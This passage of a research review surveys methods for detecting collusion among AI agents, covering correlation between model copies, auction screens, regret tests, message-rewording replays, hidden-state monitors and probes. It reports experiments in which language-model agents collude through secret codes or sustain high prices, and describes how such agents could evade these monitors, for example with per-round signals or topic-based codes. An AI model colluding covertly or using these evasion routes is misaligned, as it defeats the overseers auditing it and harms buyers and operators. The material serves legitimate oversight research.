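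Copies of one language model might end up coupled like this without anyone arranging it, because they process the same information similarly. Xu and colleagues tested this with twenty models from nineteen developers. They made sixty agents by giving each model three different prompts, and had every agent bid on the same orders. Each agent played 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

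The researchers removed the part of each agent's bids that the features of the orders could explain, then measured the correlation between the remaining parts of two agents' bids. The result depends on how much the auditor can explain. At a temperature of 0.3, the average correlation between two deployments of one model was 0.110 when the auditor used only two of the six features. It was 0.053 when the auditor used all six, along with their squares and interactions, and checked its predictions on fresh data. The table gives the results for this strictest auditor.

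| Temperature | Same model | 95% interval | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 | −0.001 |

This is real but fairly weak evidence that copies are coupled. Only the interval at temperature 0.3 excludes zero, and even there the averages for individual developers ranged from −0.05 to 0.17. The models included Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are far less capable than current ones. The copies had different prompts, though, and copies with identical prompts would probably bid more alike.

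The paper is inconsistent about whether temperature matters. Its abstract reports that the correlation falls as temperature rises, with p = 0.002, while its list of contributions describes the same trend as not significant at conventional levels. In the appendix, a test that shuffles the temperature labels within each developer's results gives p = 0.002, and a test that uses only the five averages gives p = 0.083. The correlation fell under all three auditors that Xu and colleagues considered, so the direction of the trend seems more certain than its statistical significance.

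In a simpler task, copies were much more alike. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer, some were offered a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, and others were offered a reward for giving a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two answers matched.

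| | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copies of one model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Pairs of models on average** | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Copies of a model gave the same answer in most cases when nothing depended on matching, and in more than a quarter of cases when they were supposed to differ. Copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time even when they were rewarded for differing. The models could produce other answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time.

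The models could also coordinate on purpose without communicating. They chose the number 1 in 5.8% of cases when asked for any positive number, and in 78.8% when rewarded for matching a partner's choice. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference, raising the match rate by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and lowering it by 2.0 points when differing was rewarded. Agents therefore don't need to recognise each other as copies to coordinate.

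Using a different model as the monitor would reduce this similarity, but perhaps not enough. Xu and colleagues contrast the near-zero correlation between different models' bids with Spiro (2026), who found correlations of 0.77 to 0.78 between the forecasting errors of three independently developed models. They suggest that the results differ because competent forecasters all approach the same truth, whereas bidding has no single right answer. Code review is like forecasting in this respect, so models from different developers may still miss many of the same faults.

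### Comparing two logs

An auditor with both agents' logs can test for this dependence directly. Bajari and Ye (2003) developed such a test for auctions. Competing firms' bids should be independent after the auditor accounts for all publicly observed cost information. Cartel members' bids may be dependent, for example because some members submit "phantom" bids to make the auction look competitive.

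If honest agents are independent, such a test becomes more sensitive with more data. In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, it had an even chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.22 after 200 rounds and 0.022 after 20,000. A correlation of 0.053 cannot be reliably detected in 200 rounds of one pair's bids, because chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.14 in either direction. The researchers found it only by averaging over many pairs. By the standard formula, an auditor would need about 2,800 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting it in a single pair.

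But real bidders are often far from independent. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, where firms called builders assemble transactions into blocks and bid for the right to add theirs. The data contained 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. After the researchers removed what public information could explain, 5% of the pairs they compared still had a correlation above 0.91.

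Much of this had an innocent explanation, because one operator may lawfully bid under several names. Five pairs of names each belonged to a single operator, had correlations of up to 0.992, and rarely outbid each other. With known pairs of this kind removed, a screen would need a threshold of 0.81 to flag 5% of the rest. Also removing pairs that bid at nearly the same time lowered the threshold to 0.50, still about 20 times what sampling error alone would require. Nobody has established that all the remaining pairs are honest, so the true threshold might be lower.

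More data wouldn't lower the correlation a pair needs to stand out. Among 55 pairs with long shared histories, going from 100 rounds to 3,000 reduced the correlation that chance could produce from 0.15 to 0.03, but the correlation that marked the top 5% of pairs fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. Xu and colleagues estimate that five bidders who kept their correlation just under 0.50 could take 4.6% of the seller's revenue without standing out. Builders don't run language models, so these figures show how correlated an honest market can be but don't measure correlation between AI agents. In a similar market, though, a screen wouldn't flag a correlation of 0.053.

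They respond by counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to separate conspiracy from shared operation. On one day, 40 bidding names belonged to 23 identifiable operators. Grouping the names by operator made the market look, by a standard measure of concentration, like one with between four and five equal bidders instead of 15. A company could do the same count for its own oversight. If it has five monitors and all of them are copies of the model they watch, it is relying on one model to check itself.

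### What counts as too much agreement

How much agreement should worry an auditor depends on how often independent agents would agree anyway. Suppose a tenth of the planted faults are so subtle that no reviewer could spot them, and any reviewer would catch the rest. Two honest reviewers would then miss the same tenth, as they would if they had agreed to let those faults through.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show how much a finding of excess agreement can depend on what the comparison allows for. They studied 72 language models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When the comparison allowed only for each model's accuracy, the models seemed to agree far more often than expected. When it also allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less often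 than expected.

But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes, which can hide a real dependence. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to have almost no excess agreement, because questions in their shared blind spots looked hard. The excess appeared as the researchers added models from other developers that could answer some of those questions. A company that tests whether two copies are too alike should therefore judge the difficulty of each fault with a varied set of other models, or with people.

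Jo and colleagues also prove that no amount of agreement is conclusive on its own. For any joint pattern of right and wrong answers, some hidden common factor would make the models independent once the analyst accounted for it, so the analyst has to decide which common factors are believable.

Even if an auditor rules out every shared difficulty, correlation between copies doesn't establish intent. The answers copies gave when nothing depended on matching show how much agreement their shared training alone can produce. Xu and colleagues point out that two firms whose agents run on one model might not know that their bids are linked, and that the model's supplier could be the one that gains. *Too Noisy to Collude* (2025) explains that under US law, too, suspicious price patterns aren't enough for liability without evidence of explicit communication. In the case of the rental software company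 RealPage, landlords faced penalties only after investigators found that they had directly discussed how to set the software's parameters.

A company that controls both agents can get better evidence by varying whether they benefit from agreeing. If two reviewers agree equally often either way, shared training is probably the reason. If they agree much more when it benefits them, as the models that converged on the number 1 did, they are adjusting to each other. The company could also replay or inspect the models.

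A fault that gets past both reviewers does the same damage whether they planned it or share a blind spot. The company can measure how often this happens by planting faults and counting how many both reviewers miss. With 300 planted faults and reviewers who each miss 10%, it should count about 3 if their errors are independent and about 30 if they always miss the same faults. Neither log alone shows this rate, but the company can estimate it from a few hundred rounds of both logs.

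### When one log does contain a trace

The equal-probability argument fails if coordination changes the pattern of one agent's actions over time. In the auctions that Xu and colleagues study, the argument holds only if whatever moves the bids together is new in each round. If it persists, a bidder that has just bid more than expected will probably do so again.

They simulated this with a shared signal that partly carried over from one round to the next. When half of the signal carried over, the correlation between one bidder's successive unexplained bids was 0.40. After 100 rounds, an honest bidder's correlation would rarely exceed 0.20 by chance, so an auditor could notice the difference quickly. When 90% carried over, the correlation was 0.78, and even the overall distribution of the bids looked wrong.

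Such a trace shows that something persistent is influencing the agent, but the cause may not be a partner. Demand may stay high for a week, or the agent may have private information that remains relevant for many rounds. The auditor would have to rule out these explanations before inferring coordination. An agent that knows about the test can also evade it by using a signal that changes every round.

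Explicit channels may leave traces too. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents output ten numbers each before playing simple games. They scored how evenly the agents used the available numbers, where 1 is perfectly even. In single-round games with ordinary decimal numbers, agents told to communicate scored between 0.39 and 0.54, while agents whose numbers had no purpose scored about 0.96. The difference was smaller with hexadecimal numbers, where the communicating agents scored between 0.84 and 0.93.

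Buscemi and colleagues pooled both agents' messages, but an auditor could calculate the same score from one agent's output. The score would probably be less effective against agents trying to hide their communication. The agents in this experiment were told to communicate and had no reason to make their messages look random.

### Screens that use every bidder's data

Procurement auctions give auditors much more information, because all the bids often become public afterwards. The auditor can then see whether a different bid would have won, so firms don't have to explore. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues use the bids to test whether each firm was best-responding, even though they don't know its costs (*Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, 2021, the working version of their 2022 article). Their data cover about 7,100 auctions by Japanese cities and 78,000 by a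 national ministry, all won by the lowest bidder.

The screens estimate what would have happened if a firm had bid slightly more or slightly less. In the city of Tsuchiura, firms won 22.6% of the auctions they entered. If a firm had cut its bids by 2%, it would have won 66.2%. For a bid of 100, this cut would have been unprofitable only if the work cost more than about 97. A firm with costs that high has little to lose from missing a contract, so it should have wanted to raise its bids. Other bids were rarely close to the winning one, so an increase of 0.08% would have lost almost no contracts. No single cost explains well why firms neither cut their bids nor raised them.

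Chassang and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the share of bids that could have been competitive. For Tsuchiura, the limit is 87% if they consider only the small increase, and 40% if they also consider cuts and assume that firms earn a markup of at least 2.5%. When they tested the thirty most active firms in each dataset separately, they found that 18 of the city firms and 24 of the national ones must have made some non-competitive bids. In three industries that the Japanese competition authority investigated, the limit was higher after the investigation began, as expected if collusion had declined.

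These screens need every bidder's data, but they still test for best response, so they are closer to a regret test than to a comparison of two logs. A firm passes if its bids would be competitive under some assumption about what it knew. Agents that coordinate through a signal would therefore pass if following it is in each agent's interest. A firm can also fail without colluding, for example because it has mistaken beliefs about its rivals. Chassang and colleagues doubt that mistakes explain their results, because the forgone profits were large and the firms had many chances to learn.

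Other screens use the joint data to study who wins. Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, focus on auctions where the winning and losing bids were very close. An incumbent may win most contracts because its costs are lower, but in a near tie between competing firms, that advantage should hardly affect which one wins. If incumbents also win most of the near ties, the firms have probably arranged the result.

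Firms can also learn to pass screens based on joint data. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that a group of firms' bids began to pass a test for bid-rigging after an intervention, but other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had changed their bids to conceal it.

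## Regret and other tests on language-model agents

Economists designed the regret test for software that picks prices from a list. A language-model agent writes text, and its tasks may differ between rounds. To calculate its swap regret, an auditor needs a finite set of actions, the probability of each action in each round, a payoff for each outcome, and enough rounds with similar choices. Some kinds of work meet these requirements much better than others.

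| | Setting prices | Reviewing code | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comparable actions** | Prices on a list | Approve or flag | None, unless the auditor sorts programs into categories |
| **Action probabilities** | Stated by the agent, or estimated by resampling | Estimated by resampling | Hard to estimate, since each sample is a whole program |
| **Scored outcomes** | Profit, if the auditor knows the cost | Only for changes that someone checks | Test results, which miss some faults |
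| **Similar rounds** | Many | Many | Few |

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a design in which the model writes down a probability for each price on a list every 25 periods, and ordinary software then uses those probabilities to draw the prices. The log can therefore contain the exact probabilities, and the software could give every price a small minimum probability, as the 2024 regret test requires. If the seller can see its rival's prices and the auditor knows how buyers respond to prices, the auditor can calculate what every price would have earned without the probabilities.

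Most agents just choose an action after some reasoning, but the auditor can estimate the probability of each action by giving the model the same prompt many times and counting the replies. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, replayed 233 logged prompts from a trading agent. The most common reply matched the logged action 89% of the time, so resampling seems to reproduce what an agent usually does. The probabilities of rare actions are much harder to estimate. If an action never appears in 3,000 replies, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 0.001, and each logged round would need its own 3,000 replies.

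Writing code is the hardest case because two programs rarely count as the same action. The auditor could test only a decision that comes up in every task, such as whether to run the existing tests before submitting. But that decision affects everything the agent does afterwards, and the log doesn't show how the rest of the task would have gone if the agent had chosen differently.

### How much regret language models have

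*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, a 2024 paper, tested language models on sequences of decisions and repeated games, with feedback after each round on what every action would have earned. In many of these settings, total external regret (not swap regret) grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round shrank.

Newer models do well, but not perfectly, on single decisions under uncertainty. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared their choices with the best choice given the true probabilities, adjusting for the size of the stakes.

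| | Three features, with reasoning | Three features, without | Five features, with reasoning | Five features, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 0.011 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.057 |

These models had no partner to collude with, so the figures show how much regret ordinary mistakes can cause. Swap regret on the same decisions would be no higher, apart from chance variation, because it counts only the information that the agent's actions reveal. Even so, an auditor who set a threshold of 0.01 might fail an honest agent. Turning off a model's reasoning to save money could make this mistake more likely.

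Better reasoning won't necessarily lower swap regret in repeated games. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that reasoning models eventually reach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game by learning to predict their opponents and respond well. But tit-for-tat cooperation between patient players is such an equilibrium, and it has high swap regret. The paper predicts that agents that consider only the next move will generally be unable to sustain such arrangements, while agents that plan further ahead will succeed. A more capable agent might therefore be more likely to fail the test.

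A company whose language-model agent failed the test would have to retrain it or override its choices. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) studies how to train a model directly on swap regret. Its theory covers single-layer models, which are far simpler than the models companies use as agents.

None of these papers measures the swap regret of a current model in a repeated game. Pricing experiments give a rough idea of what an audit would find.

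### High prices and what an audit would make of them

Bichler and colleagues put language models in a market where every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. In one design, each model sees recent prices, including its rival's, and picks a single price in every period. Two such agents can keep prices well above the competitive level. If they charge the same high price and split the buyers, either could almost double its profit by slightly undercutting the other. Each agent's regret is then about as large as its profit, so both should clearly fail a regret test.

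Prices moved towards the competitive level in a market of two agents that wrote down probabilities and saw a summary of past results instead of the full history. An auditor therefore can't predict from the model alone whether a seller will pass. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) examined the same issue in repeated routing games, varying whether agents saw other agents' actions and whether they saw their own past payoffs or past regret.

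When Bichler and colleagues mixed the two designs, high prices could persist even though only one agent clearly passed up profit. The agent that picked single prices set a high price, and the other learned to undercut it slightly and take the buyers. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to make some sales. This resembles the market in which one seller posts random high prices and a no-regret rival profits from them. The second agent plays close to a best response, so it might well pass an audit while buyers overpay.

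High prices among language-model agents also depend on which agents are paired and how they are prompted. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical agents that valued future profits kept prices above the competitive level, and pairs of differing agents did so less. A simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost and below the one-round equilibrium. The instruction protects buyers, but an agent that charges too little also has regret, because it would have earned more at a higher price. A regret test could therefore fail an agent for obeying an instruction not to collude.

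A regret test has the advantage of not depending on an agent's explanation of its decisions. Reading those explanations is not a reliable substitute for the test. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intentions accurately but gave a poor account of how it reached its prices. The model whose account best matched its decisions also kept prices above the one-round equilibrium.

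### Regret calculated for a group

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, use regret to look for collusion among agents that are supposed to work together. Their agents divide up software tickets, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings. Each combination of actions x has a joint reward F(x), which the whole group should maximise. A coalition S, meaning some subset of the agents, counts as collusive if it lowers this reward by at least Δ:

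$$F(x^*)-F(\tilde{x}_S,\bar{x}_{-S})\ge\Delta$$

Here x* is the best combination or, if nobody knows the best one, what the group normally does. The coalition's actual actions are $\tilde{x}_S$, and $\bar{x}_{-S}$ is a baseline for everyone else.

To find out whether the coalition benefits, Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's own regret in the round:

$$\delta_i=\max_{b}\ r_i(b,x_{-i})-r_i(x)$$

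where $r_i$ is the part of the joint reward credited to agent i, and the other agents' actions stay fixed. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition. If each coalition member could have gained 0.1 by choosing another ticket, and each of the others could have gained 0.5, the coalition advantage is 0.4.

This reverses how economists interpret regret. Two agents that secretly reserve the best tickets for each other have little regret, while their colleagues have more. If an auditor tested only one coalition member's log and scored it by that member's own rewards, the colluder would look better than an honest agent.

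In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested nineteen models. They gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs on the same tasks in which all the agents shared one public channel. The coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models. Chance alone would produce at least 11 increases about a third of the time, and the average rise of 0.31 had a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19. But the conversations did change. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated them for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average rating rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

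According to the paper's abstract, most models have a propensity to collude when they have a private channel, but the evidence comes mainly from what the agents wrote. The best evidence of an effect on actions is a longer test of GPT-4.1 mini, in which the coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues chose that model because it had already shown a large effect, and they call the result exploratory. When they explicitly told the two agents to maximise their combined reward, the coalition advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models.

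Some agents planned to collude and then didn't, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". For example, Kimi K2 agents instructed to collude gained no significant advantage, even when they chose their tickets first, because they didn't take the better choices available. No regret test would detect such a plan, because the plan had no effect on payoffs, but a company would probably want to know about it.

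Regret against the group's optimum can also miss successful collusion. In the hospital task, one agent controls the shared supplies. When coalitions that included this agent tried to benefit themselves, the group's regret stayed at its normal level of 0.04 to 0.09 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but the coalition usually gained an advantage over the others. Only the comparison between coalition members and other agents revealed this advantage.

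Colosseum therefore needs more than one agent's log. The auditor has to know the group's objective, every agent's actions, the reward of each alternative, and which agents form the suspected coalition. Researchers have all this in a simulation, and a company might have it for a team of agents it runs itself. Each task also has only one round of actions, so the method doesn't yet cover favours that an agent returns later.

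### Tests that use other evidence

Several recent tests that don't use regret could each detect something a regret test misses, but they all need access to more than a record of actions and payoffs.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What it could add to a regret test |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a message and replay the agent's response | The agent's logged prompts and a working copy of its model | Finds secret signals that both agents benefit from following |
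| Monitor hidden states that agents pass to each other | The hidden states, and control runs without the suspicious message | Finds messages that never appear as text |
| Train a probe on agents' internal activity | The internal activity of each agent it monitors | Might find attempts that fail or cost nothing |
| Map how pricing algorithms respond to each other | A fixed copy of every seller's pricing policy | Finds threats without knowing the sellers' costs |

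### Rewording a message

Denamganaï's test is the closest to what a company could do with its own agent's records. It rewords a message the agent received, keeping the meaning the same, and checks whether the agent now acts differently. An honest agent should act the same way, but one that follows a code hidden in the wording will respond to the change.

Rewording might also affect an innocent agent, so the test repeats the procedure with an outsider, a fresh instance of the same model in the same position but without the agent's private instructions and notes. If z is the original message and z′ the reworded one, the result is

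$$\text{gap}=\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_B(z),\pi_B(z')\big)-\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_C(z),\pi_C(z')\big)$$

averaged over rounds. B is the agent, C is the outsider, and π gives the probabilities of their actions after reading the message. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities, ignoring their signs. If the agent keeps its price in 90% of replies to the original message and 30% of replies to the reworded one, and lowers it otherwise, the distance is 0.6. If the outsider keeps its price half the time in both cases, its distance is 0 and the gap is 0.6.

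Denamganaï tried this in simulated markets, each with three sellers and three buyers, all running DeepSeek V4 Flash. In ten markets, two of the sellers shared a code: a message beginning with S meant "keep your price", and one beginning with L meant "lower it". In ten others, the sellers had no code. For comparison, another model read all the sellers' messages in each market and judged whether any of them were colluding.

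| Kind of market | Gap | Markets flagged by the message reader |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Two sellers share a reward | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| They share a reward, and one openly states its plans | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| They share a reward and a code | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| They share a code, and one openly states its plans | 0.48 to 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

The gap was large only when there was a code. The message reader was useless, partly because honest sellers also discussed minimum prices. When it was given only the messages of the seller sending the code, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

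Regret tests have a serious weakness, because two reviewers who are rewarded for agreeing will pass even if a secret phrase decides their verdicts. To address this, a company could reword the descriptions of code changes and check whether its reviewer's verdicts change more than an outsider's. It wouldn't need the other reviewer's log or any payoff data.

The test can't detect collusion that uses no messages. It also can't detect a code in which the choice of topic carries the signal, because rewording keeps the topic. The experiment was also easy in some ways, since Denamganaï invented the code, wrote the sender's messages, and assumed that the colluders didn't expect the test. Copies of one model pose a further problem. Xu and colleagues found some dependence between two deployments of the same model. If agents had learned a code in training, an outsider with the same weights would follow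 it too, and the gap would shrink. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider that runs on a different model.

### Looking inside the models

Agents can communicate without text if one model passes its hidden state, the numbers it computes while processing its input, directly to another. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, built a monitor for such messages. It checks whether a message looks unusual compared with harmless ones, then whether the receiver acts differently than it would have if the message had been blocked or replaced. It also checks for internal features that rarely occur in harmless messages.

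Kaur and colleagues tested the monitor in simulated auctions where some bidders tried to keep bids low. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The monitor's average was 0.993 when both agents came from the same model family and 0.854 when they came from different families.

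The setting favoured the monitor. The models were small, at most about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers had designed the secret message and told the receiver to interpret it. In some of the collusion cases, the agents also colluded in ordinary text. In markets with 25 to 100 bidders, the comparison with a blocked or replaced message separated the cases perfectly on its own, while looking for unusual messages did little better than guessing. As in the rewording test, the useful evidence came from changing the message and observing the response. A company can do this only if it controls the system that passes hidden states between the agents.

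Other monitors use probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. These probes reportedly achieved nearly perfect results, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* gives a less flattering explanation. The paper describes simulations of 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews in which some agents received secret instructions to push the group towards the wrong decision. Others received the same instructions with a note saying that they had declined, and these agents refused to take part.

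A published probe had an AUROC of 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, no better than guessing. A second published method, which the researchers had to rebuild, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. The researchers' own best probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, but only 0.61 when they removed the instructions from the model's input. The probes were mostly detecting the instructions. A regret test avoids this mistake because an agent that refuses to collude acts like an honest one and gets the same payoffs.

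Probes can still detect something about the decision to collude. One was trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and were free to join or refuse. With the instructions removed, it separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. A version trained on more varied examples caught 45% of attempts and falsely flagged 1% of innocent discussions. If one discussion in a thousand involved collusion, it would raise about 22 false alarms for every attempt it caught.

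Unlike a regret test, a probe could find attempts to collude that never affect an outcome. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the wrong option before the vote, and most of these attempts failed. A probe might also find a goal that no prompt mentions. When the researchers trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, one probe distinguished them from honestly trained agents with an AUROC of 0.995. But on another group's records of agents that had started colluding openly without instructions, a probe did no better than guessing, while a word-counting classifier reached 0.89.

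### Mapping a pricing policy

A log records what an algorithm did but not what it would have done if a rival had cut its price. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) assume that an auditor can query each seller's algorithm for the price it would charge in any situation. If two sellers respond only to the last round's prices, each pair of prices determines the next pair, and the auditor can draw these steps as a graph.

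With three possible prices, there are nine pairs. When the sellers compete, all nine may lead straight to the low price. When they collude by punishing price cuts, most pairs lead to a round of low prices and then back to the high price. This punishment round is a bottleneck that many paths go through.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn developed their measures on all 101 equilibria of a three-price game, then tried them on 1,800 pairs of algorithms trained with Q-learning. The correlation with how far profits exceeded the competitive level was 0.67 for the size of the bottleneck, −0.67 for the number of price pairs leading directly to the final outcome, and 0.57 for the average number of steps to reach that outcome.

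The method doesn't use costs, demand or even the actual prices, so it avoids the problem of a seller whose prices would be non-collusive if its costs were higher. It could also help prevent false alarms, since a seller that has regret because it learns badly may have no punishment scheme.

This measure mainly misses collusion sustained by permanent punishment. If the sellers never return to the high price after a cut, the largest part of the graph looks competitive. Of the 28 equilibria in the three-price game that looked competitive by this measure, 27 contained such a scheme. The trained algorithms rarely behaved this way, but an agent that knew about the audit might.

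Language models are much harder to map because they choose partly at random and may respond to a long history. With 15 prices and two sellers, there are 225 possible histories of one round but about 3 × 10²³ of ten rounds. A company could instead test its own agent on a few well-chosen cases, by editing a rival's price cut into a logged prompt and replaying it. If the agent responded with a lower price, that would be weak evidence of punishment, since a competitive seller might do the same. Stronger evidence would be a price so low that it reduced the agent's own profit in that round, followed by a return to the old price.
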